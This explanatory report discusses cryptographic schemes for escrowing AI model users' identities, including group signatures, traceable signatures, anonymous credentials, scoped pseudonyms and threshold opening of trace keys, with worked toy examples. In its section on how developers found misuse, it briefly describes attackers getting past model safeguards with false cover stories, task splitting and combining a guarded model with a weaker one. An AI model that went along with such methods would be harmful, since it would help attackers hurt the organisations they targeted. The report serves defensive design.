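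Formal models of group signatures were slow to cover the removal of members. *Foundations of Fully Dynamic Group Signatures* (Bootle, Cerulli and colleagues, 2016) extended the definitions to groups that members can leave as well as join. Bellare and colleagues warned in 2003 that if the group's public key changes after each departure, someone who checks an old signature against successive keys may learn when its signer joined and left.

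### What the definitions guarantee

Three properties define a secure group signature. They differ mainly in who may be working for the attacker.

| Property | What the attacker cannot do | Who may be helping the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Tell which of two members signed a message | The developer, the identity checker and other members, but not the trace party |
| Traceability | Make a valid signature that the trace party cannot correctly open | Dishonest members, and anyone who has stolen the trace key, but not the identity checker |
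| Non-frameability | Produce a signature and a proof that blame a member who did not sign | The identity checker, the trace party and all other members |

Anonymity is defined by a game in which the attacker names two members and a message, receives a signature from one of them chosen at random, and guesses who signed. A scheme is anonymous if no attacker with realistic computing power does noticeably better than chance. The attacker may hold both members' signing keys, so someone who stole Alice's laptop could not use her key to find her old requests in the developer's logs. Bellare and colleagues concluded that unlinkability is technically the same property as anonymity.

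In the strongest version of the game, the attacker may also ask the trace party to open any signature except the one in question. The proof for the Boneh-Boyen-Shacham scheme leaves this out, on the grounds that the trace party will probably control openings carefully. Delerablée and Pointcheval objected that openings will inevitably happen, and that the formal guarantee no longer holds after the first one. This is a gap in the proof, not a known way to unmask people. But an AI developer that regularly sends cases to a trace party is in the same position as the attacker in the stronger game, so an escrow system should use a scheme that meets the stronger definition.

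These guarantees depend on keeping the identity checker and the trace party separate. A company that held both keys could unmask any request it obtained. It could also enrol a fictitious customer and sign requests in that name, so investigators who traced them would find no real person. Having two organisations hold the keys prevents the checker from opening signatures and the trace party from enrolling people. Dividing the trace key among several holders would further limit what any one of them could do.

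Because anonymity holds even against the identity checker, OpenAI or Anthropic could inspect passports and issue credentials itself without being able to tell which customer sent a prompt. This works only if the developer does not hold the trace key and the group is large enough that enrolment dates and writing habits do not identify people. An independent identity checker would still be safer, because the developer would not have both the prompts and the list of names.

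Sakai and colleagues found an attack that the standard definitions do not rule out. Non-frameability stops others from blaming Alice for a signature she did not make, but it does not stop a dishonest member from claiming a signature that she did make. In what they call "proxy confession", someone who had attacked a hospital could bribe or threaten another customer into forging a proof that the customer had sent the request. They found that an efficient scheme by the cryptographer Jens Groth allowed this, and they repaired it with a fairly simple change. They also proposed a requirement called opening soundness, which prevents anyone from producing convincing proofs that two different people made the same signature.

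The usual definitions leave another gap that a dishonest trace party can exploit. *Foundations of Dynamic Group Signatures* (Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig, 2025; revised October 2026) presents a scheme that satisfies these definitions but lets the trace party make valid signatures that belong to nobody who enrolled, even if the identity checker is honest. Krenn and colleagues designed the scheme to expose the gap, so it does not show that schemes in use have the same flaw. In a know-your-customer system, a trace party with this power could sell access to people whom no one had checked. The paper defines three additional properties that rule out such problems and gives a construction that has them.

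### Finding all of one suspect's requests

Suppose the trace party opens the request used in the hospital attack and identifies a suspect. Investigators will want to know what else that person asked the model. If the developer's logs contain ten million requests and 300 are the suspect's, the trace party can find those 300 under an ordinary group signature only by opening all ten million, which also links every innocent customer to their requests.

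Kiayias, Tsiounis and Yung proposed a more selective method in *Traceable Signatures* (2004). They acknowledged that it "may sound paradoxical" to protect privacy by adding ways to remove it. In their scheme, a manager can open one signature, as before, or release a trapdoor, a secret number that can be used to find all of one member's signatures. A member can also prove that a signature is her own.

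An investigator uses the suspect's trapdoor to test a pair of values in each signature. Suppose the trapdoor in the toy system is 6. The suspect's software picks a fresh random number for each request. If it picks 4, the signature includes 2^4 = 16 and 16^6 = 4, and if it picks 5, the signature includes 2^5 = 9 and 9^6 = 3. The investigator raises the first value to the power 6 and checks whether the result matches the second. If an innocent customer's trapdoor is 3 and the random number is 4, the signature includes 16 and 16^3 = 2. This fails the test because 16^6 is 4, and the investigator learns only that the suspect did not send the request.

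Several investigators can run this test at once on logs held in different places, so a developer does not have to send its logs to the trace party. The investigators cannot use the trapdoor to sign as the suspect, because the suspect's key contains another secret that the manager never learned.

That other secret also lets a member claim a signature. If someone else took credit for a vulnerability report that Alice wrote with a model, she could prove she sent the original request without exposing her other requests. Her software would not need to store the random numbers it used for each signature.

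For a developer this is clearly better than opening everyone's signatures, but whoever holds the trapdoor can recognise every past and future request the suspect makes with that credential. A court that wanted to authorise a search of only one week's requests would have to keep the trapdoor from the developer and have someone else run the test on that week's logs.

The original design also gives the manager too much power. One manager both enrols members and opens signatures, and it knows everyone's trapdoor from the moment they join. If it obtained the developer's logs, it could follow any customer without opening any signatures, so a developer could not safely act as its own identity checker. The trapdoor is also part of the member's key, so a thief who took Alice's laptop could find all her past requests in the logs. The stronger definition of anonymity for group signatures requires past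 signatures to stay anonymous even if the member's key is stolen.

*Lacan* (Takada, Yoshinaka et al., 2026) uses traceable signatures in a network that hides who is communicating with whom. If a sender breaks rules that the recipient published in advance, a trusted verifier opens the sender's signature and gives the recipient the sender's identity and trapdoor. The recipient stores the trapdoor, tests each new connection against it and refuses any that match. An AI developer could enforce a ban in the same way, at least until the offender obtained a new credential.

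A newer variant could suit developers' business customers. *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Sun, 2026) describes a scheme in which an enrolled member can admit others without involving the group manager. It is intended for visitors to office buildings, but Alice could use it for the 2,000 users of her chemistry app. Each user's requests would be linkable to one another, and the manager could trace them to Alice as the sponsor, but Alice would still have to know who her users were. The arrangement resembles OpenAI's safety identifiers, except that cryptography would enforce the link between user and sponsor.

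### Size, speed and use

A Boneh-Boyen-Shacham signature contains three group elements and six exponents. In 2004 it took 192 bytes, at a security level comparable to 1,024-bit RSA, which is no longer adequate. On BLS12-381, a curve that many current systems use, each of these group elements would take 48 bytes and each exponent 32, for a total of 336 bytes.

Signing takes eight exponentiations and no pairings, and checking a signature takes six exponentiations and one pairing. Good software computes a pairing on this curve in about a millisecond on one processor core, so checking should take a few milliseconds.

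The 2004 traceable signatures are larger because they rely on RSA-style arithmetic. With a modern 3,072-bit modulus, the seven group elements in each signature take 2,688 bytes, excluding the rest of the proof. In tests of Lacan with a modulus of this size, setting up a connection took the sender and the recipient around 100 million processor cycles each, or roughly 50 milliseconds at the base speed of the server processor used. Most of that time went to the traceable signature.

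A customer who waits several seconds for a model's answer would hardly notice this delay. A developer receiving 10,000 requests a second would need about 500 processor cores to check them all, a small expense compared with running the model. Takada and colleagues reduced the work by signing once per session instead of once per packet. A developer could also accept one signature per session, but could then link all the requests in that session.

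Direct Anonymous Attestation, a close relative of group signatures, lets a security chip prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. The computer industry adopted it in the mid-2000s. Intel reported in 2016 that it had issued more than 2.4 billion keys for its own version, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). Intel later moved its SGX secure-computing technology to conventional signatures, and in 2025 it closed the EPID-based service for checking SGX machines.

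These systems show that anonymous membership proofs can work at the scale of a large AI service. They are weaker evidence for identity escrow, because neither has a trace party. A manufacturer can revoke a compromised chip without knowing who bought it, so the operators never had to protect a key that could unmask everyone or decide when to unmask someone. Road vehicles were one of the original motives for short group signatures but did not become a major use. The main US design for securing messages between cars instead gives each car batches of short-lived pseudonymous certificates.

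### Known attacks and quantum computers

Designers have so far responded to attacks on the underlying mathematics by choosing larger numbers rather than abandoning the schemes. In 2016 Kim and Barbulescu published a faster way to attack many pairing-friendly curves, which cut the estimated security of a popular 254-bit curve from about 128 bits to about 100. This is one reason newer systems use BLS12-381.

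Cheon's 2006 attack solves problems of the strong Diffie-Hellman type faster when the attacker has more related values. Group members can derive such values by pooling their keys, so the attack becomes stronger as the group grows. Against BLS12-381, a coalition of a million members could at best reduce the work of finding the identity checker's secret from about 2^128 steps to about 2^118. That is still far from feasible, but a system that expects hundreds of millions of users should allow for the attack.

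A large quantum computer would break all the practical schemes described so far, because it could compute discrete logarithms and factor large numbers efficiently. Anyone who had one could forge membership, or compute the trace key from public information and use it to open every signature in a developer's logs.

Replacing the signature scheme later would prevent new forgeries but would not protect requests already in the logs. A prompt that Alice sends in 2026 stays anonymous only until someone who has the logs also has a quantum computer that can break the scheme. The US standards agency NIST proposed in a November 2024 draft plan to disallow today's quantum-vulnerable public-key methods after 2035. Some secrets in people's prompts, such as a diagnosis or a confessed crime, could still harm them in 2035.

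Cryptographers have built group signatures that should resist quantum computers, but they are much larger than conventional ones. In 2021, Lyubashevsky and colleagues presented a scheme whose signatures are about 200 kilobytes regardless of the group's size. It relies on lattice problems, as do NIST's main post-quantum standards. Each signature would be larger than most prompts, since 200 kilobytes of plain English is more than 30,000 words.

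In 2022, Beullens and colleagues produced much smaller signatures with another kind of mathematics, called isogenies. These take 6.6 kilobytes for a group of 64 and grow slowly as members join. But they are slow to compute, and researchers disagree about how large the numbers must be to resist a quantum attack. The same work includes a lattice version, whose signatures take 89 or 126 kilobytes for 64 members, depending on the level of protection.

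NIST's post-quantum standards cover ordinary signatures but not group signatures, so a developer that adopted identity escrow now would probably use a scheme that a quantum computer could break. The developer could reduce the danger by deleting signatures after a fixed period, such as a year, but nobody could then unmask an attacker whose request was discovered later.

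## Anonymous credentials and limited-scope pseudonyms

A group signature proves that an enrolled customer sent a request but reveals nothing else about the sender, so it would not have helped Anthropic in June 2026, when the US government's order on Fable 5 depended on users' nationality. The developer also cannot tell when one customer has sent every step of an attack. Anonymous credentials let Alice prove chosen facts about herself without giving her name, and scoped pseudonyms let the developer link her requests for a limited time.

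David Chaum suggested in 1985 that people could deal with each organisation under a different pseudonym and still carry credentials from one to another. The practical designs that followed required users to get a new signature from the issuer for each showing they wanted to keep unlinkable. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* described a system in 2001 that let a user get one credential and show it any number of times, without contacting the issuer again and without anyone being able to link the showings.

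### Signing a list of facts

Alice's credential is the identity checker's signature on a list of values. After examining her passport, the checker might sign her name, date of birth, citizenship, registration number, the date it last checked her against the sanctions lists, and an expiry date. It also signs a secret number *s* that only her software holds.

Looker, Kalos and colleagues (2026), in *The BBS Signature Scheme*, specify a compact way to do this. The name comes from Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, whose group signatures relied on the equation *A*^(*x*+γ) = *g*₁, with γ as the identity checker's secret. A BBS credential adds the facts to the right-hand side (leaving out one fixed term):

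*A*^(*e*+γ) = *g*₁ · *h*₁^*m*₁ · *h*₂^*m*₂ · … · *h*₇^*m*₇

Here *m*₁ to *m*₇ are the seven items written as numbers, *h*₁ to *h*₇ are public values, and *e* is a random number that the checker picks for this credential. If Alice alters her birth year, the right-hand side changes and *A* no longer fits. Only someone who knows γ can compute an *A* that fits the new value. The pair (*A*, *e*) takes 80 bytes however many items it covers.

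To use the credential, Alice reveals the facts the developer asked for, sends a version of *A* disguised with fresh random numbers, and proves that she knows hidden values that complete the equation. The proof uses the same commitment, challenge and answer pattern as the toy proof for group signatures, with one answer for each hidden value. Its size is 272 bytes plus 32 bytes for each hidden value, so a proof that reveals one item out of seven is 464 bytes.

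In mid-2026 the IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, still listed BBS as a draft.

### Proving one fact

Nationality is the simplest case. Alice reveals the citizenship field and hides the other six values.

Proving adulthood takes more work, because revealing a full date of birth would greatly narrow down Alice's identity. She can instead prove that the hidden date is early enough. If she was born on 12 March 1990 and the cut-off on the day of the request is 5 December 2008, the gap is 6,843 days. Her software writes this number in binary, hides each digit, and proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they equal the gap between the cut-off and the signed date. Sixteen binary digits can represent any gap up to 179 years but no negative number, so a minor, whose gap would be negative, could not complete the proof. *BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON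 Web Proofs* (Bormann, 2026) proposes a credential format that supports range proofs like this one.

Sanctions lists are hard to check customers against because they change often and contain names and aliases, not registration numbers. Someone has to decide whether a customer called Ivan Petrov is the Ivan Petrov on the list. The identity checker can make that decision and sign the date of the check. Alice can then prove that the date is no more than a week old, but she would need a new credential every week.

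Alternatively, the checker could publish a sorted list of the registration numbers it has barred and sign each neighbouring pair. If 4,471 and 9,030 are neighbours and Alice's number is 5,208, she can prove that her hidden number lies between two signed neighbours without revealing which two.

Alice needs a second credential, signed by the laboratory or its accreditor, to prove that she works in a vetted laboratory. If both credentials contain the same hidden *s*, she can prove that they belong to one person. Requiring this proof prevents a scientist with a laboratory credential and a criminal with a clean sanctions check from combining the two. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya made preventing such combinations a basic requirement.

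Each fact Alice reveals also shrinks her anonymity set, as *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (Slamanig, 2025) stresses. Of 100,000 enrolled customers, 3,000 might be Belgian, 12 of those might work in vetted laboratories, and just one might work at a particular laboratory in Ghent. *Designing Anonymous Applications with Accountability Using idemix Anonymous Credentials* (Van Herreweghen, 2004) gives the extreme case of an anonymous ballot with a single voter. A developer should therefore ask whether Alice works at any laboratory on an approved list, not which one, and should ask for her nationality only when necessary.

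### Optional unmasking

Nothing described so far lets a trace party identify Alice. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya made tracing an option that the user and the verifier agree on for each transaction. If they choose it, they first agree on a text that states when the trace party may decrypt Alice's identifier, for example "if a judge finds that this request helped someone break into a computer system". Alice then encrypts the identifier for the trace party and uses verifiable encryption to prove that it matches her credential.

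Alice's software binds this text to the ciphertext. Three values, *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, carry the encrypted identifier, and she computes a fourth from them and the text:

*w*₄ = *y*₁^*r* · *y*₂^(*r* · *H*(*w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃, text))

Here *y*₁ and *y*₂ are part of the trace party's public key, *r* is Alice's random number and *H* is a hash function. The trace party recomputes the hash before decrypting. If the developer submits the ciphertext with looser conditions, such as "if the developer suspects a breach of its terms", the hash changes and the check fails. The check protects only the wording of the conditions, so the trace party still has to decide whether a judge has made such a finding. A dishonest trace party could also skip the check and decrypt the ciphertext.

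The trace party may recover Alice's legal identity or only the pseudonym under which the issuer knows her. If it recovers only the pseudonym, a laboratory could learn which of its staff had misused a model and deal with the matter itself. Users can also choose unconditional anonymity, which nobody can lift, though a developer could refuse to serve them.

### Deriving a pseudonym from a scope

If nobody can link Alice's showings, the developer cannot recognise her when she returns. A scoped pseudonym makes this possible within limits. The scope is a piece of text, such as "Developer X, 8 December 2026". A hash function turns the text into a member of a mathematical group, and Alice raises the result to the power of her secret:

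*N* = *H*(scope)^*s*

In the toy system, which keeps remainders after division by 23, suppose *s* is 5 and Tuesday's scope hashes to 3. Alice's pseudonym is then the remainder of 3^5 = 243, which is 13. It stays 13 all Tuesday because the calculation uses no fresh randomness. If Wednesday's scope hashes to 8, her pseudonym becomes the remainder of 8^5, which is 16. Another customer, Bob, whose secret is 7, has the pseudonym 2 on Tuesday and 12 on Wednesday.

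To link Alice's 13 to her 16, the developer would have to check whether the same power turns 3 into 13 and 8 into 16. In the toy system, it could try all 11 possible secrets. In a group of realistic size, cryptographers believe that no feasible method does noticeably better than guessing. This belief is called the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption.

The hash is essential to keeping the pseudonyms unlinkable. In the toy system, 8 happens to be the remainder of 3^10, so anyone who notices can raise Tuesday's 13 to the tenth power, take the remainder to get 16, and link the two days. A suitable hash function prevents this by producing group members whose relationship nobody knows.

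Alice must also prove that she used the *s* in her credential, or she could invent a new secret whenever she wanted a new pseudonym. The identity checker has to sign *s* without learning it, since anyone who knows *s* can compute all her pseudonyms. In *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026), Alice chooses one part of the secret and sends it in sealed form, and the checker adds another part. If Alice picks 2 and the checker adds 3, the secret is 5, but the checker knows only the 3. If someone stole Alice's 2 and enrolled with it, the checker would add a different number, so the thief's secret would differ from hers.

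The developer can choose the scope, and could abuse this by picking one that never changes or by agreeing on one with other developers so that they can all recognise the same customer. Alice's software should therefore refuse any scope that does not contain the developer's name and the current date.

A quantum computer could recover *s* from a single pseudonym and link all of Alice's past days, though this alone would not reveal her name. Kalos and Bernstein suggest replacing *s* with a list of secrets, which Alice's software combines differently for each scope. Observers could not link her pseudonyms, even with a quantum computer, as long as the list contains more secrets than the number of scopes they have collected. Thirty daily pseudonyms would need 31 secrets, which would add almost a kilobyte to each proof. The draft does not yet contain a proof that this works.

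### Forty requests a day

Suppose Alice sends 40 requests a day for 30 days, or 1,200 in total. The scope of her pseudonym determines how many of them the developer can link to each other.

| Scope | What the developer sees | Pairs of Alice's requests it can link |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1 profile of 1,200 requests | 719,400 |
| One day | 30 profiles of 40 requests | 23,400 |
| One request | 1,200 single requests | 0 |

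Changing from a monthly to a daily scope removes about 97% of the links. A single day's requests are also less likely to cover several of the topics that could together identify the user.

If pseudonyms change too often, the developer can't add up weak signals over time. An attacker might send six suspicious requests a day among many ordinary ones, to a developer that reviews any customer who reaches 20. With a monthly scope, the attacker passes this limit on the fourth day. With a daily scope, the count resets every midnight and never exceeds six. The developer could lower the limit to five, but it would then also review many security students doing an afternoon of coursework.

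A ban on a daily pseudonym also expires at midnight unless the system can enforce it another way. If Alice uses a new pseudonym for every request, the developer cannot even count her requests.

The narrowest scope also gives less privacy than it appears to in the table. Many chat and coding programs resend the whole conversation to the model with each new message, so the developer can link those requests by their shared text even if each uses a different pseudonym. The narrowest useful scope is therefore usually one conversation or one task.

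### How developers have found misuse

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on misuse they have stopped. The reports seldom explain what first raised suspicion, so readers cannot tell how many cases depended on a long account history. They also leave out any misuse the companies missed. But several cases show what a developer can do with an account history.

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. A developer that traces one such theft to an account can search the rest of the account for other victims and warn them. If each user's pseudonym changed daily, the developer could find only the victims attacked on the same day.

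In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same agent against about 30 organisations. The group split its work into small technical tasks that looked innocent individually, and told the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm. After noticing the activity, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and closing accounts. A daily scope would probably have hampered this investigation more than the initial detection, because at the peak of the attack the group's software made thousands of requests, often several per second, which would have stood out within a single day.

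Some attackers avoid building an account history. OpenAI's June 2025 report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who opened accounts with temporary email addresses, used each for a single conversation that slightly improved the malware, then abandoned the account. OpenAI still connected the accounts. Ordinary accounts leave traces such as email addresses and payment details, and an anonymous credential would leave fewer.

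Other misuse is visible only across many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities by collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which could look normal for a busy programmer. Anthropic detected the copying partly through similar prompts and shared infrastructure. Scoped pseudonyms would not hide similarities between prompts, and requiring a different enrolled person for each account would make 24,000 accounts much harder to obtain.

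Even a complete record of a user's requests to one developer may contain only the harmless part of a project. In 2024 Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested attacks that gave difficult but innocent-looking subtasks to a capable, well-guarded model and the rest to a weaker model with fewer safeguards. In one test, combining the models produced deliberately insecure code 43% of the time, while each model alone did so less than 3% of the time.

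A developer could set a pseudonym's scope by the type of request, with a daily pseudonym for ordinary requests and one lasting months for requests for help with exploits or dangerous pathogens. This would fit the capability tiers that OpenAI and Anthropic already use, and would leave most of Alice's activity unlinked from one day to the next. It would miss someone whose requests each looked too innocent to need the longer-lived pseudonym.

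Kalos and Bernstein describe another possibility with a hypothetical example. A buyer of hazardous chemicals uses a different pseudonym with each seller, so the sellers cannot link the purchases, but gives a monitor the secret behind all the pseudonyms. The sellers report each purchase to the monitor, which can see whether one buyer is stockpiling. A monitor for AI use could similarly receive pseudonyms and warning scores from several developers without seeing any prompts. It could connect weak signals over months, but it could also track a customer's activity across those developers, so it would need to be as trustworthy as a trace party.

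### Identity wallets in Europe

The European Union's digital identity wallet is the largest potential market for anonymous credentials. The wallet is an app that holds digital versions of documents such as identity cards and driving licences, and EDPS's *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025) compares it to a physical wallet. Member states were supposed to offer one by 24 December 2026, but practically none will, according to a Latvian official in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

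The 2024 regulation behind the wallet is unusually favourable to pseudonyms. It requires wallets to let users create them and forbids services from refusing a pseudonym unless the law requires them to identify the user. A law that required AI developers to identify their customers would let them refuse pseudonyms. The regulation also calls for techniques that prevent different uses of the wallet from being linked, and its preamble encourages the use of zero-knowledge proofs.

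A 2024 implementing regulation took a less ambitious approach, choosing the standard behind passkeys for the wallet's pseudonyms. A passkey gives each website its own key, so two sites cannot link a user by comparing keys. But the standard does not guarantee that each person has only one key per site, so a banned user could return with a new key. Pseudonyms derived from a signed secret would provide that guarantee.

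The wallet's designers proposed issuing conventionally signed credentials in batches. Alice's wallet would receive perhaps 30 copies of her credential, each with a different key and signature, and use each copy once. Two websites comparing their records would find no key or signature in common. But the issuer made all 30 signatures and can keep a list of them, so a website that shares its records with the issuer can find out which were Alice's.

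In 2024 a group of cryptographers, including Camenisch, Lysyanskaya and Slamanig, objected to this design. One of them, Anja Lehmann, argues in a later presentation that it fails the unlinkability requirement in the EU's own regulation. She says conventional signatures cannot stop an issuer and a website from linking a user when they work together. An AI developer that checked users' identities itself and used batch-issued credentials could therefore match every prompt to a passport.

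The wallet's critics also worry about how companies will use it. In Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026), digital rights groups warn that the safeguards are not ready and that the system could make Europeans easier to track. Germany plans to release its app, d-you, in January 2027. Experts who advised the German parliament warned of over-identification, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Klappt das mit der digitalen Brieftasche?* (2026). More services may ask people to prove who they are if doing so takes only two taps.

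Voters in Switzerland, which is not in the EU, narrowly approved a national electronic identity in September 2025. According to *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Credentials for E-ID*, from the Lausanne research centre C4DT, the government decided to introduce it in two stages and leave the strictest privacy features for the second. C4DT is working on that second stage with unlinkable signatures and zero-knowledge proofs.

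### Proofs for existing documents

BBS signatures would solve the linking problem, but governments and phone makers have built their systems around an older signature scheme, ECDSA. Google's method keeps the issuer's existing signature and has the phone prove in zero knowledge that it holds a validly signed document. Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat, who designed the method at Google, reported in 2024 that a phone could produce a proof about a standard digital identity document in about 1.2 seconds. Google began using the method for age proofs in its Wallet app in 2025, with the dating app Bumble as an early partner, and published the code that July.

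At this speed, Alice's phone would take 48 seconds to compute the proofs for her 40 daily requests. A coding agent that sends several requests per second could not make a proof for each one, but it could make one proof at the start of a session. ISRG, the non-profit behind the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, is also working on zero-knowledge proofs, which its partners plan to build into an EU wallet.

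A website that receives one of these age proofs learns that the user is old enough. It doesn't get a pseudonym that would let it recognise a returning offender, or a ciphertext to send to a trace party. An AI developer could use the proofs to keep out children, but would need additional mechanisms to ban or identify anyone.

### One credential per person

In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, then at OpenAI, and colleagues at Microsoft, Harvard and elsewhere proposed a credential that proves only that its holder is a real person. Each issuer would give a person at most one. The holder would have a different pseudonym with each service, and neither the issuer nor the services could link these pseudonyms, even by working together.

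For an AI developer, the limit of one credential per person is more useful than the proof of humanity, because software sends most API requests. An operation like the one that copied Claude would have to recruit thousands of people, or buy or steal credentials. But each issuer applies the limit separately, so if a developer accepted credentials from five issuers, one person could hold five accounts unless the issuers compared their records.

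Adler and colleagues acknowledged that such a system could exclude people, discourage free speech and give too much power to issuers and services. In a 2025 study, Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people in the United States and Europe about the idea. Participants suggested periodic biometric checks, expiring credentials and government supervision of issuers. These measures might make the credentials more trustworthy, but people would have to deal with issuers more often and governments would have a larger role.

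The proposal has no trace party, so a service can exclude an offender but cannot have them identified. Its pseudonyms also have a very wide scope, because a person keeps the same one with a service indefinitely. This makes bans last, but it would let a developer collect everything Alice asked over many years in a single profile.

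## Dividing and auditing the power to unmask

A trace party that holds a whole decryption key can secretly unmask any request it obtains. It needs only a copy of the data, and decrypting that copy doesn't change the developer's logs or notify Alice. *Auditable Credential Anonymity Revocation Based on Privacy-Preserving Smart Contracts* (2019) points out that most earlier designs gave users no way to tell whether someone had corrupted the judge who held the key.

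Kohlweiss and Miers (2015), in *Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow*, expected that governments willing to tamper with hardware, break into systems and coerce people would eventually get even an honest trace party's key. Some designs therefore divide the key among several holders, while others make each use of it leave evidence that outsiders can check.

### Threshold opening

Suppose a court, a regulator and a civil-liberties group share the trace key, and any two of them together can use it. In the toy group-signature system, the trace party's secret key was 7 and its public key was 13, the remainder when 2^7 is divided by 23.

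The usual way to divide such a secret, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, is to make it the height of a straight line at *x* = 0. Here the line is 7 + 3*x*, so the secret is 7. The court's share comes from the line's height at *x* = 1, the regulator's from *x* = 2 and the civil-liberties group's from *x* = 3. Each share is the remainder after dividing that height by 11, because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this system, so the shares are 10, 2 and 5. Any two holders can work out the line and therefore the secret, but one holder alone learns nothing, because a single share is compatible with every possible secret.

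But whoever drew the line would know the whole key. Gennaro, Goldfeder and Ithurburn, in *Fully Distributed Group Signatures*, avoid this for the identity checker's key by having the holders generate it together. The same method works for the toy trace key:

1. Each holder picks a random line of its own. The court picks 4 + *x*, the regulator 9 + 5*x* and the civil-liberties group 5 + 8*x*.
2. Each publishes 2 raised to the power of its own starting number. These values are 16, 6 and 9.
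3. Each privately sends the other two the height of its line at their points. The regulator receives 6 from the court and 10 from the civil-liberties group, and calculates 8 from its own line.
4. Each adds its three heights to get its share. The regulator's total is 24, which leaves 2.
5. Anyone can multiply the published values to get the public key. The product of 16, 6 and 9 is 864, which leaves 13.

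The three starting numbers add up to 18, which leaves a remainder of 7, but nobody sees all three. The holders commit to their values before revealing them, so the last to reveal cannot choose a value that steers the result. They also publish enough information for each holder to check the points it receives. The court's slope is 2, so it publishes 2^2 alongside its 16. The regulator can then confirm that 2^6 equals 16 · 2^2, since both leave a remainder of 18.

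To open a request, each participating holder computes a partial decryption. Alice's encrypted identity in the earlier example was (16, 6), and the trace party opened it by computing 16^7 = 18. The regulator now computes 16^2 = 3 with its share, and the civil-liberties group computes 16^5 = 6. The formula for extending a line from points 2 and 3 back to zero gives weights of 3 and −2, so they combine their results as:

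3^3 / 6^2 = 18

Dividing the 6 in Alice's ciphertext by 18 gives 8, her identity number. The holders have not revealed their shares, so the key remains divided for the next case. If they send their partial decryptions only to a judge, only the judge learns the number.

A dishonest holder could still frame someone. If the regulator submitted 4 instead of 3, the calculation would give 12, which belongs to another customer. Each holder must therefore attach a zero-knowledge proof that it used its real share.

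Systems can also divide the power to enrol people, so that no single issuer can create fictitious customers. Gennaro and colleagues say this is harder than dividing the trace party's power, because the issuers must jointly calculate an inverse involving their secret key without any of them learning the key. *Short Threshold Dynamic Group Signatures* (Camenisch, Drijvers and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheme that lets a system set separate thresholds for enrolment and unmasking. For instance, enrolment could require two of three identity checkers, and unmasking could require three of five trace-key holders.

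This extra protection doesn't have to make Alice's requests larger. A signature in the scheme by Camenisch and colleagues contains two group elements and three exponents, which would take 192 bytes on the BLS12-381 curve, compared with 336 bytes for the Boneh-Boyen-Shacham scheme, which doesn't divide the power to unmask.

### How many holders?

Suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, meaning it would help unmask people improperly or a thief has its share. Suppose each also has a 5% chance of being unavailable when investigators need it.

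| Holders needed | Chance that corrupt holders can unmask people | Chance that too few holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Three of three | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |

If unmasking requires two of three holders, the chance that exactly two are corrupt is 3 · 0.05² · 0.95, or 0.7125%. Adding the 0.0125% chance that all three are corrupt gives 0.725%. Requiring all three holders makes abuse much less likely, but about one legitimate case in seven would then fail because a holder was unavailable.

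In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to rerun its leadership election because decrypting the votes required all three trustees' keys and one trustee had lost theirs. The association then changed its rule to require only two of the three keys.

The small percentages in the table also depend on the holders failing independently, which they would not do if one government could compel all of them. If there is a 2% chance that a government does so, the chance of improper unmasking is about 2.7% when unmasking requires two of the three holders and 2.0% when it requires all three. Adding holders in the same country cannot bring the chance below 2%. Similarly, one flaw could expose all the shares if the holders keep them with the same cloud provider or in the same brand of secure hardware.

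China's new identity system for AI agents divides the power to unmask between two bodies of the same state. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity and gives the State Information Center, a body under the national planning agency, only a reference number. The center links that number to the person's AI agents but never learns the name. To trace an agent, a legal authority must compel the center to hand over the number and then compel the ministry to look it up.

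This arrangement protects people from a thief or a rogue official at either agency. But no technical control stops the state from compelling both agencies, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They add that threshold encryption has the same limit if all the key holders are in one jurisdiction, and that the state would probably appoint those holders in a national system.

He and colleagues argue that two separate demands at least leave records at two agencies. But each agency logs only its own step, and nobody can currently combine the logs to check a complete trace. Anyone who could combine them would have both halves of the information, and so could also identify people.

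Threshold opening does not create a reliable record either. *VeilAudit* (2025) describes a system for auditing blockchain transactions that records which committee members approved an unmasking, and when, before they decrypt anything. But members could secretly exchange their partial decryptions by email, because decryption does not require the record.

### Police, judge and NGO

The cryptographic forensic trail gives part of the unmasking power to someone whose job is to object. Mishra, Chevalley and colleagues designed it in *Frontdoors, Not Backdoors* (2026) for national identity systems such as the EU's wallet and the Swiss e-ID, because they were concerned that someone could sell anonymous proofs of age online without being caught.

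Each time Alice shows her credential, her software attaches a freshly randomised encryption of her identity, called the trail. If the police have probable cause to suspect misuse, they ask a judge for a search warrant. The police, the judge and a non-governmental organisation (NGO) that defends digital privacy then jointly run a protocol that decrypts only the relevant trails. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Accountability for Anonymous Credentials* (Mishra and Burkhart, 2026), allowed for more than one NGO.

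Mishra and colleagues say that even if the police and the judge colluded to track people, the NGO could detect the misuse and block further use. In an AI system, an NGO that usually took part in five decryptions a month would notice a request for 5,000. A single case built on false evidence would be much harder to catch. If the police and the judge agreed to call a journalist's harmless request part of an attack, the NGO might learn the truth only after she had lost her anonymity. It could then refuse to help with the next case.

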